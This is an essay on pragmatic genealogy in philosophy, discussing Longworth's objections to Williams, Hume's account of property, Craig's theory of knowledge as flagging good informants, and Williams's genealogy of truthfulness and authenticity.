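Longworth objects that both tests, on a natural reading, count only the reasons someone could have had before adopting a belief. Williams requires that holders of the old view have reason to welcome the new one. This requirement would be redundant if anyone could have any reason that someone else has, so Williams must think that people's reasons depend on what they already care about. Wiggins seems to want the considerations that justify a belief also to explain how someone arrived at it, which they can do only if they were available to him beforehand.

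Restricting the test in this way is understandable, but Longworth thinks it mistakenly assumes that every reason for having a belief must also have been a reason for forming it. The argument for the restriction is that if people had no reason to change their minds until after they had changed them, then something other than reasons, such as conquest or fashion, must have caused the change. Learning this would seem to call for less confidence in the new view.

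Suppose a man joins a choir because his doctor recommends singing for his lungs. After a year he can hear how the altos answer the basses, and he values the music for that. The doctor's advice explains how he came to value the music, but he now values it for a reason he could not have fully understood before he joined. Political changes may work the same way. A nobleman who loses his privileges might discover how good it is to have neighbours who are not afraid to contradict him.

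Longworth also finds a regress. If a belief is in good standing only when earlier beliefs provided reasons for it, those beliefs need support from still earlier ones, and so on without end. So either no belief is ever fully vindicated, or some beliefs are in good standing without coming from earlier reasons. He suggests that Williams might stop the regress at beliefs that nobody could fail to have. But everyone might share the same mistake, and a belief can be knowledge without being universal or resting on earlier beliefs. For example, a woman who looks out of her window and sees a fox in the garden knows it is there, even if nothing she believed a moment before gave her reason to expect one.

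Wiggins can accept the case of the fox. Longworth proposes a second reading, on which a belief can be explained by something the believer could not have known in advance. The fox's presence both causes the woman's belief and justifies it. But this explanation will persuade only people who already think there was a fox. Similarly, an abolitionist may say that she came to condemn slavery because she saw that it was wrong, but a slaveholder will not accept this account. Saying that she saw clearly amounts to saying that she had better genealogical luck than the slaveholder.

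Longworth illustrates the consequence with a case from the historian Eric Hobsbawm. A community in the Peruvian Andes had disputed pasture with neighbouring estates since the late sixteenth century. In each generation, older men who could not read took boys up to the pastures and showed them the boundaries of the land the community had lost. If the first of these men knew the land was theirs, and the others passed this on faithfully, the community may know it today. A visiting historian might still be unable to confirm it, because the only evidence is the testimony in dispute, but her failure would not show that the community is wrong. Longworth concludes that people should not treat a belief as discredited merely because a genealogy has failed to vindicate it. A history can strengthen their existing reasons, or show that some of those reasons conflict, but he denies that it can be the fundamental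 test of what they believe or value.

The best reply on Williams's behalf is that he did not design his condition to separate good outlooks from bad ones. He thought liberalism failed it, yet he remained a liberal. Longworth himself says that the condition's official purpose is to establish when the history of a subject matters to that subject, and that an outlook may fail the condition and still be better than the one it replaced. Longworth's objection has more force against Williams's later use of "vindicatory" for a history that lets people keep their confidence in a value, if that confidence is supposed to depend on reasons they had in advance.

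We also have good reason to look for considerations that people on both sides can weigh. Members of a cult often say that nobody can see the truth of its teachings before joining. They would say this just as readily if the cult had damaged their judgment as if the teachings were true, so their saying it is no evidence either way. The man in the choir, by contrast, can play a recording to a sceptical friend and tell him what to listen for. The friend may not hear it at first, but he can ask people who have left the choir whether they still hear it.

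## Hume and Craig on ideas that answer human needs

Williams's test compares an outlook with the one it replaced, but some ideas are so old and widespread that nobody can say what they replaced. Every language seems to have a word for "know", and every recorded society has had some rule about who may use what. A philosopher can still ask what people would lack without such an idea, and whether that gives them a reason to keep it. Queloz calls this kind of account a pragmatic genealogy. It is part model and part history, and it explains an idea by the practical needs it serves. Smyth (2023) writes in *Purity and Practical Reason* that the method arguably began with Hume, and that its most prominent practitioners since then are Craig and Williams.

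### Hume on property

Hume mostly uses "justice" to mean respect for other people's property. Property is puzzling because nothing you can observe in a coat makes it yours rather than mine. Queloz (2021), in *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences*, contrasts Hume with Locke, who looked for a natural relation between a person and a thing that would make the thing his. Hume asked instead why people came to treat things as belonging to anyone.

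An honest man today repays a loan because he thinks it right, but Hume argues that this cannot have been the first motive for honesty. He holds that an action is virtuous only because of the motive behind it, so if the only motive for repaying loans were that repaying them is virtuous, the explanation would be circular.

In *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume begins with how badly nature has equipped human beings. A lion has large appetites but also the strength to satisfy them, and a sheep is weak but needs only grass. Humans need food, clothes and shelter, and alone they can barely get them. By living together they gain strength, skill and safety. Sexual attraction and affection for children lead them to form families even if they don't foresee these benefits, and children learn the benefits by growing up in a family.

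Larger groups run into trouble over possessions. Nobody can take away my peace of mind, and an enemy who injures my body gains no use of it. But a thief can take my coat and be as warm in it as I was, and there are not enough coats for everyone.

Hume thinks people are generous as well as selfish. He observes that most heads of families spend most of their money on their wives and children. But he thinks this limited generosity is almost as dangerous to a large society as selfishness, since a father who would not rob his neighbour for his own sake might do it for his daughter's. Untaught moral feelings don't correct this bias, because they lead us to approve of people who favour their own families.

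The remedy is a convention by which each person leaves other people's possessions alone on condition that they leave his alone. Nobody has to promise anything, just as two men rowing a boat fall into a common stroke without discussing it, because each sees that he gets nowhere unless both keep it up. The rule about possessions develops gradually in the same way, as people find out what happens when they break it. Queloz adds that each person must also realise that the others see the advantage, since a rower who expected his companion to stop would stop too. Hume concludes that only greed restrains greed, once people notice that they acquire more where possessions are safe.

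Hume supports this account by imagining cases where its conditions don't hold. If nature supplied everything in abundance, or if everyone cared for others as much as for themselves, nobody would need property. Close friends already share most things, and nobody owns the air. Hume also mentions water as too plentiful to own. In dry countries, people claim rights to wells and defend them fiercely, as his account would lead us to expect.

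Hume did not believe that people had ever lived without such rules, because any parent with several children has to lay some down. He calls the state of nature "a mere philosophical fiction" and compares it to the way a physicist may treat a single motion as if it were made up of two, while knowing that the two never occur separately. Similarly, a philosopher may consider how people's passions would lead them to act without understanding to guide them.

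### Why Hume's account does not expose justice as a fraud

Hume thinks justice is artificial, but he denies that this makes it a deception, and he criticises writers who had traced all of morality to the tricks of politicians. He grants that politicians praise honesty because it makes people easier to govern, and that parents drill it into their children. But he says that if people had no moral feelings to begin with, words like "honourable" would mean no more to them than words in an unknown language.

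A trick also stops working once its victims see through it, but Hume's two rowers can row just as well when each knows exactly why the other is rowing. Someone who learns Hume's account of property already has the reason it gives for following its rules, because she wants to keep her own possessions. This is what Hume means when he says that the rules of justice are artificial but not arbitrary.

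But self-interest does not support every just act. If a good man returns a fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", Hume says, the public is worse off, and the man may be poorer too. The benefit comes from the whole system of rules. In a large society, the damage one theft does to that system is hard to see, and a clever person may decide to keep the rules except when he can safely profit by breaking them. Hume later called such a person the sensible knave. If everyone reasoned this way, the convention would collapse.

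Hume therefore needs a second motive, which he finds in sympathy, our tendency to share other people's feelings. When we hear of a robbery that does not affect us, we share the victim's distress and disapprove of the robber. We then judge ourselves in the same way, partly because we feel how others see us. On this account, self-interest led people to set up the rules, but sympathy leads them to call obeying them a virtue. So a woman who returns a lost wallet because it would be wrong to keep it is not secretly calculating her own advantage.

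Adam Smith complained that Hume sometimes made it sound as if we admire a good man for the same reason we admire a chest of drawers. The complaint has some basis in Hume's later essay *Of Justice*, which opens by proposing that public usefulness is the sole origin of justice and that reflection on its benefits is the sole foundation of its merit. It is less fair to the *Treatise*, where our approval of justice begins with sympathy for the people whom injustice hurts.

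Hume admits that he has no argument likely to convert the knave. His account is also limited because he measures everyone's gain against having no property rules at all. Queloz notes that the rules Hume defends, such as ownership by first occupation, long possession and inheritance, closely resemble the law of Hume's day. A labourer who owned nothing could agree that society needs stable property rules and still want different ones.

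### Craig on the good informant

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, Craig (1990) proposed to explain the concept of knowledge by starting from what it does for the people who use it. Philosophers have usually tried to define knowledge instead, traditionally as justified true belief. But someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief without knowledge. Philosophers added further conditions, and their critics kept finding new counterexamples.

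Craig drew on Williams's remark that philosophers tend to think about knowledge as examiners do. An examiner already has the answer and asks whether the candidate knows it. Much more often, the person asking is an inquirer, who lacks the answer and wants to find somebody who has it.

*The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) sets out Craig's account in detail. Craig imagines a small community of people who talk face to face, generally cooperate, and differ in their skills. They need true beliefs about their surroundings, such as whether a tiger is near, but none of them can find out everything alone. A man in long grass cannot see the tiger, but a woman up a tree can, so he depends on her for information. He also needs a way to pick her out, because others willing to answer may be guessing or lying.

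Craig asks what this man would want in an informant. She should be honest, and as likely to be right as his purposes require. He must be able to reach her now, understand what she says and come to believe it. He must also be able to recognise her as a good informant before he has the answer. Much of Craig's account depends on this last requirement. The man cannot check people's beliefs about the tiger against the tiger itself, because if he could, he would not need to ask. He has to rely on a sign that he can detect and that regularly goes with being right, such as being up the tree.

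A typical good informant has all of these features, but Craig does not offer them as a definition, because people may find the concept useful even when one or two are missing.

The simple concept that the man needs, which Kusch and McKenna call "protoknowledge", differs from our concept of knowledge. It depends on what he happens to want and whom he can reach. He applies it only to other people, and he does not distinguish between someone who is reliably right and someone who is right by luck. Such a concept becomes less closely tied to one inquirer's needs through a process Craig calls "objectivisation". Kusch and McKenna describe four steps in this process.

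First, people begin to apply the concept to themselves. When someone asks who knows where the tiger is, the woman in the tree has to consider whether she does.

They also recommend informants to one another. Suppose the man is only going to fetch water, and is content to ask a boy who is right nine times out of ten. His neighbour is about to let her small children out to play and wants someone more reliable. To give useful advice to people whose purposes he doesn't know, he should name someone who would satisfy the most cautious of them. The standard for a good informant therefore rises as recommendations reach more people.

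In the third step, a recommendation becomes a sign of a good informant, so people can call someone a knower without having seen her in a tree. Finally, people acting as a group may not care whether each of them can reach the informant, as long as one of them can.

This process ends in the idea of someone who would be a good informant for inquirers in any circumstances. That explains why we refuse to count lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose a boy in the tree mistakes a striped blanket for a tiger and shouts a warning, while a real tiger lies unseen behind a hut. He is right that there is a tiger, but a cautious villager who learned how he reached his belief would not send anyone to him for information.

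Craig tests his account by asking whether it explains what philosophers have noticed about knowledge. Some say that a knower must have used a reliable method, others that the facts must have caused her belief, and others that she must be able to give good reasons. Good informants usually meet each of these conditions, so each theory is plausible, and Craig thinks the theories conflict only when their defenders generalise too far. He also discusses why people hesitate to say they know that a lottery ticket will lose, even when its chance of winning is one in ten million. His account can explain this hesitation, since an inquirer deciding whether to throw the ticket away would want better information than the odds.

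### What Craig's account vindicates

Craig concluded that the core of the concept of knowledge results from "certain very general facts about the human situation". Queloz shows how a claim like this can give us a reason to keep a concept. The people in a genealogical model have needs that create a problem, which a new concept would solve. They could arrive at the concept by small steps, using abilities they already have, so they would have reason to adopt it. If we have similar needs, we have a similar reason to keep our version.

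This reasoning supports using the concept of knowledge, but it does not show that any particular person knows anything. A village may have excellent reason to distinguish people who know from people who don't, and still trust a fraud who has learned to look knowledgeable. The account also tries to explain why the sceptic's demanding standard for knowledge and our ordinary confidence both come naturally to us, but it does not refute the sceptic's claim that nobody ever meets the standard.

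Kusch and McKenna point out that Craig paid little attention to the difference between subversive and vindicatory genealogies in his work of the 1990s, and took it up only in 2007. In 1990 he was mainly trying to explain the concept of knowledge. Queloz has done more to turn that explanation into a defence of the concept.

### People who know but do not inform

Many people know things without being good informants. For example, a thief knows where he hid the money but will never tell anyone. MacBain (2004) calls the good informant the central and perhaps most problematic part of Craig's method.

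Kusch and McKenna discuss two examples from the philosopher Mikkel Gerken. In one, a man chatting about the history of science says that Galileo knew in 1616 that the earth goes round the sun. His friend already knows that it does, so he doesn't need Galileo to tell him. In the other, a husband offers his wife coffee by telling her there is some in the pot. She hates coffee, as he ought to remember, and her reply, "I know there is coffee in the pot," isn't an offer to inform him about it.

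Objectivisation is most of the answer. Once people recommend informants to others, they can also talk about who was a good informant in the past, or who would be one if he were willing to speak. Galileo was in a position to inform the people of his time. The detective who says the thief knows where the money is means that the thief has information worth extracting. Kusch and McKenna think the wife is telling her husband that she already has the information, and leaving him to work out why she has not poured herself a cup.

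That last reply is a little strained. It is easier to admit, as Kusch and McKenna do, that the word "know" has more than one function. Other philosophers have suggested that people use it to signal that an inquiry can stop, to give assurance or to honour someone. The concept of knowledge may be like a Swiss Army knife, which has several functions, none more basic than the others. Kusch and McKenna therefore doubt that Craig should have called the informant the "core" of the concept. *Homo sapiens* developed out of *Homo erectus*, they say, but nobody thinks that *Homo erectus* is the essence of *Homo sapiens*. If they are right, Craig has found one good reason for having the concept, and there may be others.

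Hilary Kornblith objects instead that animals know things without flagging informants. He regards knowledge as a natural phenomenon, like gold, and thinks we should investigate it by studying animal behaviour instead of our concepts. Craig can accept that animals know things because, as Queloz emphasises, he is explaining the concept of knowledge and not knowledge itself. A hawk needs to know where the mice are, but it doesn't need to identify other hawks that know. Even if knowledge is like gold, one can ask why people wanted a word for it. We may learn much less about knowledge from the answer than Craig's readers hoped, but it would still give us a reason to keep the word.

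### Whether the account presupposes knowledge

Timothy Williamson, who thinks that knowledge is more basic than belief and that nobody can analyse it into simpler parts, objects to Craig's starting point. Craig assumes that people need true beliefs about their surroundings. Williamson asks why he does not assume that they need knowledge. If they do, Craig seems to have started with the thing he meant to explain.

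Queloz replies that Craig could claim just that people need the truth about where the tiger is, and leave open whether they need to believe it or to know it. He adds an argument from Williams's 1978 book on Descartes. People who want true beliefs cannot first collect some beliefs and then keep the true ones, because to believe something is already to take it to be true. They also cannot get true beliefs by wishing for them, or make a policy of being right by accident. They have to use methods that generally lead to the truth, so in practice they are looking for knowledge.

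This argument doesn't undermine Craig's account, though it may seem to help Williamson. A historian who explains how people came to have the concept of poison may assume that some plants were poisonous before anyone had a word for it. Craig's account would be circular only if the villagers already needed the concept of knowledge to acquire it. They don't, because the man in the grass only has to notice that people up trees tend to be right about tigers.

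But if he can manage with that, it is not clear why he needs a new concept. Michael Williams, another philosopher who has drawn on Craig's work, argues that the villagers could get all the information they need without any special vocabulary. Kusch and McKenna answer that people cannot identify a good informant to others without a word for one. This is a good answer, but it makes the man's own search for information less important than Craig's opening suggests, because the need for a general word seems to begin when people recommend informants to one another.

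### Whether the state of nature is bad prehistory

Craig denied that his argument depended on prehistory. His villagers watching for tigers do sound like a guess about early humans, and nobody has evidence about how they talked. But he used "the state of nature" to mean a kind of situation that occurs in every community, including ours. A traveller in a strange town with a sick child, looking for someone who can tell her where the nearest doctor is, faces the same problem as the man in the grass.

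If Craig is describing a present situation, one may wonder why he tells a story about development. Miranda Fricker, who has used the method, later proposed to do without the story. She takes a typical present-day case of a practice, asks what purpose it serves, and explains other cases as variations on it. Queloz, in *When Genealogy Is Called For*, answers with the example of queuing. People can easily see that queues prevent quarrels about who goes first. But if they came to queue simply because it is decent, and stopped thinking about quarrels, anyone who studied their present motives could miss the purpose of queuing. A model in which people do not yet queue would make that purpose obvious.

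Fricker has also warned that philosophers can put whatever they like into a state of nature. Kusch and McKenna reply that Craig is building a model, as scientists do, and that we can test a model even though it simplifies and may distort. The steps in the model should be plausible given what we know about people and societies, and they should lead to a concept that resembles ours. Craig's account does fairly well on both counts. The second test is weaker than it sounds, though, because Craig knew the philosophical puzzles about knowledge before he designed a story to explain them. His account would be more impressive if it predicted something he did not know. Kusch and McKenna suggest that psychologists could investigate whether children's understanding of knowledge develops in the order we would expect from objectivisation.

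Craig assumes that his villagers are willing to share what they know, but a villager who has found the only ripe fruit may prefer to keep quiet. Williams took up this problem in his own genealogy of truthfulness. Fricker objects that the villagers also seem to have no prejudices. If the men never listen to girls, they will ignore a girl in the tree even when she can see the tiger. The community then has reason to keep the concept of knowledge but improve the signs it uses to recognise informants.

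### Whether the method favours relativism

Absolutists hold that exactly one system of standards for judging beliefs is correct. Relativists hold that there are several such systems, which sometimes give conflicting verdicts, and that none is absolutely correct. Kusch and McKenna, in *The Genealogy of Relativism and Absolutism*, argue that Craig's method can explain why both views are attractive. As people recommend informants to wider circles, they need a common standard, and they enforce it with praise and blame until it seems to bind everyone, as absolutists believe. Relativism appeals to people partly because specialists such as judges and sailors need different things from their informants, and partly because it is often more tactful to tell someone that he was right by his own standards than to quarrel with him.

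Kusch and McKenna tentatively conclude that the method is nevertheless not neutral and that it threatens absolutism, for two reasons. First, a genealogy presents our standards as things people made in response to contingent human needs, while an absolutist thinks the correct standards existed anyway. Second, absolutists often claim to speak for common sense and leave their opponents to prove them wrong, but neither side can claim this advantage if the same needs lead people towards both views.

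The first argument's conclusion does not follow, because a need can explain why people adopted a standard without settling whether the standard was correct before they adopted it. People probably learned to count because they had animals and debts to keep track of, but that does not mean they made it true that seven and five are twelve. Kusch and McKenna also concede that someone can think we made our standards without being a relativist, since all human beings might have made the same ones.

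Their second argument is better. If people would feel that there is a single correct standard whether or not one exists, the feeling is poor evidence for absolutism. The argument removes some of the support for absolutism without showing that it is false, and it weakens the relativist's appeal to intuition in the same way.

Craig's starting point also limits how far a relativist can go. The villagers want to know where the tiger is, and its location does not depend on their standards. A village that relies on dreams to locate tigers will lose more people than one that posts a lookout. Kusch and McKenna can accept this, because they deny that Craig's method implies all systems of standards are equally valid.

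## Williams's genealogy of truthfulness

Craig's account explains why people need to recognise good informants, but says less about why an informant should take care to form true beliefs or share them honestly. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) tries to explain why people value this care and honesty for their own sake. He thought the question had become urgent because many people now insist on not being deceived while doubting that there is any truth.

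### The demand for truthfulness and the doubt about truth

Williams thinks the demand for truthfulness produces doubt about truth. For example, a historian might show that the standard histories of her country flatter its ruling class, and write a better one. Then a critic finds a bias in hers. After this has happened several times, it may seem more honest to stop claiming that any history is true. But if there is no truth about the past, it is hard to see what this honesty consists in. The critics also rely on some history being true, since their evidence is what earlier historians did.

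Williams uses the name "deniers" for people who reject truth or its importance. Their opponents, whom he calls the party of common sense, point out that the deniers know what day of the week it is. Williams accepts this reply but thinks it settles little. Someone can know the date of every battle in a war and still tell a false story about why the war began. The deniers' suspicions about such stories may be justified, and Williams wants to know whether people can take these suspicions seriously and still care about the truth.

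Williams's subject is how people seek and tell the truth. He thinks the concept of truth has no history, because nobody could believe or assert anything without it. He also doesn't think that truth, as a property of sentences, has a value. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, explains this with one of Williams's own examples, a mother who believes against all the evidence that her child survived a crash. It matters enormously to her that her belief is true, but what she values is the child's survival. When people speak of the value of truth in general, Williams takes them to mean the value of wanting to know it, finding it out and telling it to others.

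Williams credits Nietzsche with discovering the problem. In section 344 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche asks why anyone would want truth at any price. People who only wanted to avoid the harm that deception does would often settle for a useful falsehood. He concludes that those who want truth at any price have a moral commitment not to deceive anybody, themselves included. He traces this commitment to the belief, shared by Plato and Christianity, that truth is divine. Someone who has given up that belief needs another reason to care about truth, or has to admit that she has none.

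Williams takes over this question, the name of the method and Nietzsche's contempt for comforting falsehoods, but he does not accept that Nietzsche was a denier. The deniers like to quote an early essay in which Nietzsche calls truths illusions and suggests that all concepts falsify the world. Williams thinks Nietzsche later saw that this was confused. "Snake" is a human concept, but that does not mean the world contains no snakes. Williams also says Nietzsche was wrong to claim that there are no facts, only interpretations.

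Williams also tells a more favourable history than Nietzsche's. He wants to give truthfulness "a decent pedigree", so that people can learn its history and still respect it, as they can with Hume's account of property. In her foreword to the 2025 edition of *Truth and Truthfulness*, Miranda Fricker says that the book's question is Nietzsche's and the first part of its answer is Hume's. She adds that the academic movements Williams criticised have lost much of their influence, but online algorithms now threaten the plain truths people need to hold in common before they can disagree.

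### Pooling information

Williams imagines a small society whose members speak one language and co-operate, but are not all related and have no writing. Like Craig's village, it is a model and not a guess about prehistory. A woman who walked to the river this morning knows whether it has flooded, and a man who stayed with the children does not. She need not be cleverer, because she knows from having been there. Williams calls this a purely positional advantage. Everybody has it sometimes and lacks it at other times, so they all do better if they pool what they know.

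The woman could spoil the pool of shared information by glancing at the river from a hilltop and reporting her guess as a fact, or by looking carefully and then lying. Williams uses "Accuracy" for the dispositions that lead people to do their best to acquire true beliefs, and "Sincerity" for those that lead them to say what they actually believe. He regards both as virtues, though Accuracy may sound more like a skill. Walking down to the bank takes time and may be dangerous, and the woman will want to believe that she can cross if her sister lives on the other side. An accurate person has to resist laziness and wishful thinking, much as a sincere person has to resist the temptation to lie.

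Accuracy mostly benefits the person who has it, since she too needs to know about her surroundings, while sincerity mostly benefits other people. A hunter who has found a deer may prefer to keep it for his family and not tell his neighbours, though he would still like them to tell him about the deer they find. Game theorists call him a free rider, and if everyone reasons as he does, the group will soon have no shared information.

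Williams argues that the existence of language does not solve this problem. He agrees that nobody could learn a language among people who always lied, because children learn to speak partly by hearing sentences when they are plainly true, such as "Mummy has just gone out of the room". But this gives the hunter no reason to be honest today, since millions of people lie every day and language survives. Some philosophers have argued that every lie damages the practice of making assertions. But they have not said how much lying would destroy it, and the hunter can reason about one lie as Hume's knave does about one theft.

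The problem also arises among people who are not selfish. Williams considers two people who would each rather deal honestly than profit at the other's expense. Each still does worst if he is honest and the other cheats. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual honesty is worth 3 to each of them, cheating an honest partner 2, mutual cheating 1, and being honest with a cheat 0. If one of them thinks his partner will be honest with probability *p*, honesty is worth 3*p* to him on average, and cheating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Honesty is the better choice only if *p* is greater than one half. Two people who both prefer honesty may therefore cheat each other because neither is confident enough that the other will be honest.

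If two people each know that the other is honest only when honesty benefits him, each has to work out whether it benefits the other today, and whether the other thinks it does. Each has much less to work out if he knows that the other would be ashamed to deceive him. Williams concludes that people need to treat trustworthiness as good in itself, and to know that others do too. He argues that no society can get by if its members value truthfulness only as a means.

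That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Adam Smith's baker deals fairly because he wants his customers to come back, and Queloz concedes that a society could in principle secure truthfulness by rewarding it with material benefits. But people can reward honesty only when they can recognise it. The hunter's neighbours cannot pay him for telling the truth about a deer they have never heard of. If they appoint inspectors to follow him, the inspectors will need to be truthful too. Rewards can secure some of the truthfulness a society needs, but it is hard to see how they could secure all of it.

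### Two conditions for an intrinsic value

Truthfulness may not be good in itself, even if a society needs its members to treat it as though it were. The philosopher Colin McGinn made this objection in his 2003 review of Williams's book, and a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agrees with him that Williams shows only that truthfulness is useful.

Williams replies that two conditions are together sufficient for a thing to have intrinsic value. The first is that people need, or very nearly need, to treat it as good in itself to satisfy basic human purposes. The second is that they can do so coherently, so that valuing it still makes sense to them when they reflect on why they do. If both conditions hold, he says, people have constructed an intrinsic good and are not just pretending, because nothing further is needed to make the value real.

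The second condition is demanding because nobody can come to value honesty for its own sake just by noticing that it would be useful to do so. People need to connect honesty with other values and feelings, and these have varied. Queloz mentions honour and shame in ancient Greece, and freedom, equality and self-respect at other times. A woman tempted to lie to a friend today might think that she would be manipulating him, and be ashamed of that. In contrast, G. E. Moore tried to identify intrinsic goods by asking whether a thing would still be good if nothing else existed. That is a poor test for Sincerity, because people can only be sincere if there is someone else to speak to.

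Williams's argument depends on the view, which Queloz states openly, that there are values because people value things. A need to believe something does not usually make it true. A climber may need to believe he can jump across a crevasse in order to jump his best, but his need does not make the crevasse narrower. If the value of honesty were like the width of the crevasse, Williams's conditions would show only that we need to believe in it. But if values depend on people valuing things, it makes much less sense to ask whether something that people need to value, and can value with full understanding, is really valuable.

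McGinn's objection therefore has force for anyone who thinks that values exist independently of us, but it has less force against Williams's own aim. Most people already value truthfulness for its own sake, and according to Queloz, Williams wanted to show that they have good reason to continue, not to give truthfulness a new value.

### Self-effacing functionality

Queloz gives the name "self-effacing functionality" to the feature that makes truthfulness useful only if people do not practise it for its usefulness. He sets four conditions for a practice to have this feature:

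- The practice is useful to the people who engage in it.
- Their motives for engaging in it do not depend on its being useful in each case.
- It would be unstable or ineffective if they engaged in it only when it was useful.
- This fact helps to explain why they have the motives they do.

Many useful habits fail the third condition. People eat sweet fruit because they like it, but if they lost the taste for it they could still eat it for their health. Truthfulness is different because other people need to rely on it exactly when it does not benefit the speaker. Queloz quotes Thomas Nagel's remark that promises, property rights and the rule of law share this feature.

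McGinn suspected that Williams's account was utilitarianism in disguise. That would be embarrassing, because Williams was one of utilitarianism's best-known critics and had attacked the version his account most resembles. An indirect utilitarian holds that only well-being is good in itself, but recommends that people treat honesty as good in itself because they will be better off if they do. Williams objects that this position fails once people reflect on it. For example, a doctor could spare a patient some distress by lying, and is sure that nobody will find out. She feels that she should not lie, but when she asks herself why, the only explanation she can find in the theory is that it is generally useful for doctors to feel that way. The feeling is not useful in this case, so she has no reason left not to lie.

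Queloz answers that the indirect utilitarian has to believe both that honesty is good in itself and that it is only a means. Williams does not have to believe that it is only a means. He shows that it is useful for people to value honesty for its own sake, and this usefulness does not compete with their reasons for being honest. The doctor may tell the truth because her patient trusts her and has decisions to make about his own life. The need to pool information explains how people came to have such reasons, but she doesn't have to think about it when she talks to him.

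An indirect utilitarian could say much of this too. She could agree that usefulness explains the doctor's attitude, and that the doctor should normally act on thoughts about trust. But if those thoughts conflict with what would produce the most well-being, she is already committed to the view that well-being determines what is right. Williams is not, since he never accepted that well-being is the only thing good in itself. His doctor can still be tempted to lie. She may reflect that the pool of information will survive one kind lie, and she cannot use the genealogy to rebut this. To resist, she has to care about her patient's trust already. Williams would not always want her to resist, because he did not think every lie was wrong.

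### Whether the story is redundant

McGinn also argued that if usefulness is what justifies truthfulness, the story about an imaginary society is redundant, because Williams could have said what truthfulness is for without it.

Williams thinks an account of this kind is false if applied directly to real people. An honest accountant reports a loss because it occurred and the shareholders are entitled to know. An explanation that mentioned only the human need to pool information would leave out her reasons, and the practice would not work without such reasons. The model lets Williams discuss the use of truthfulness separately from everything else people have come to see in it.

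The main argument is that if people were truthful only when it benefited them, they could not trust one another enough to pool what they know. McGinn is right that the narrative is optional, because the argument doesn't depend on the river or the hunter. But we still have to imagine people who lack a value that we have, and work out what would go wrong for them. This comparison has the same function as Queloz's society without queues.

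### Thucydides, Herodotus and the distant past

The second half of Williams's book is about real history. Rorty, who reviewed the book in the London Review of Books, admired this half but had trouble seeing how it continued the first. The halves are connected because the model shows that people need some form of truthfulness, but leaves open which form they will develop and which other values will support Sincerity in a particular society. People in the model have a reason to care about what happened at the river yesterday, but hardly any to care about what happened a thousand years ago.

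Williams illustrates a change in Greek attitudes to the distant past with Minos, a legendary king of Crete. Herodotus says that Polycrates of Samos was the first Greek he knows of who planned to rule the sea, leaving aside Minos and anyone else before him. Thucydides, who wrote a little later, begins his history of Greek sea power with Minos and treats him as a king like any other. Williams thinks this difference marks a new idea of the past. Thucydides insisted that Minos must either have lived some definite number of years ago or not have lived at all. Earlier Greeks told stories about Minos without insisting on this, though they already distinguished true from false reports of recent events. Williams calls the older conception of the past local and the new one objective. He warns against assuming that the earlier Greeks would have shared our conception if they had been more rational, an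 assumption he considers little more than a compliment to ourselves.

In the *Classical Quarterly* article *Truth, Truthfulness and the Beginnings of Ancient Greek Historiography*, Kindt (2025) argues that Williams chose the wrong historian. She thinks Herodotus was the first to conceive of truth as a problem and to grapple with Accuracy and Sincerity. She cites a passage about Egypt in which he separates what he saw from what he only heard. In another, he reports that several people claimed to have buried the Persian general Mardonius, and says he does not know who did. Herodotus also writes that the Persians consider lying the most disgraceful thing of all. Yet he has Darius, their future king, defend the view of truthfulness that Williams thinks no society can live by. Darius argues that liars and honest people both want to gain something, and that if there were nothing to gain, honest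 people would lie and liars would tell the truth.

The remark about Minos is weaker evidence than Williams supposed. Herodotus says that Polycrates was the first of what people call the human race, and translators disagree about what he means. He may be setting Minos aside because the stories made him a son of Zeus, rather than because he thought of Minos's age as a vaguer sort of time.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that Herodotus cares about the order of events and about explaining them. The reviewer's claim that Herodotus dated events by Olympiads is doubtful, since Greek historians adopted that system later. But the reviewer's main suggestion, that the objective idea of time emerged from a wider cultural process rather than from one thinker, is plausible.

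If these critics are right, Williams was wrong about Thucydides, and probably wrong to look for a single turning point. His argument for Accuracy and Sincerity is unaffected, because it comes from the model. Even his historical example requires only that people once had a looser idea of the distant past and later began to apply their everyday standards to it, whether Herodotus made the change or many Greeks made it gradually. The example would fail if people had always thought about the remote past as we do, but dating the change a generation earlier does not show that they did.

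It is also unclear why the change was an improvement. A villager's need for information gives him little reason to prefer a true account of Minos to a good story. Queloz finds a further reason in Williams's later chapters, where truthful history matters to liberals because their politics depends on a fear of cruelty, which knowledge of past atrocities keeps alive. This is a good reason to study massacres truthfully, but a weaker reason to be truthful about the history of Cretan sea power.

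### Rousseau and Diderot on authenticity

Williams's other main example is the ideal of authenticity, or being true to oneself, which developed out of Sincerity in the eighteenth century. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that a truthful person had only to reveal himself completely. In his *Confessions*, he admits that as a young servant he stole a ribbon and let a girl in the household take the blame. He assumed that he had a definite self to reveal, and that he could see it if he was honest enough.

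Denis Diderot was less confident of this. The main character of his dialogue *Rameau's Nephew* talks with shocking frankness about flattering rich people in exchange for dinner, but his moods and opinions change from one minute to the next, so nobody could rely on him. Williams sides with Diderot. He thinks the mind contains many half-formed wishes, fears and images, and that a person has to turn some of them into steady beliefs and intentions before he has much to be sincere about.

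On Williams's account, other people help a person form settled intentions. If a friend asks a man to help her move house on Saturday, he may want both to be helpful and to stay in bed, and he may have had no settled intention before she asked. Once he has said yes and she has hired a van, he has a reason not to change his mind. If Williams is right, people become authentic partly through being trusted, and not by looking inward alone.

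This connects authenticity with the trust people need to pool information, but it does not show that they need the ideal of authenticity. A society can pool information without admiring people for being true to themselves. A defender of authenticity has to say what it does for people in a society like Rousseau's or ours.

### Acceptance that power produced

Williams also describes how history can subvert a claim to authority. Rulers often defend their position by pointing out that their subjects accept it. According to what Williams calls the critical theory test, acceptance produced by the rulers' own power does not justify their authority. A critic can apply the test by asking whether the subjects would still accept the authority if they understood how they had come to accept it.

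Suppose the landowners in a valley run the only school and teach their tenants' children that God has assigned every rank its duties. The children grow up believing this. One of them later learns that the landowners chose the lessons to keep the rents coming in. He looks for other support for the doctrine and finds none. The tenants' agreement shows that the teaching worked, but it does not count in the landowners' favour, because the tenants would have agreed whether or not the landowners deserved their position. The landowners might still have some other claim to the land.

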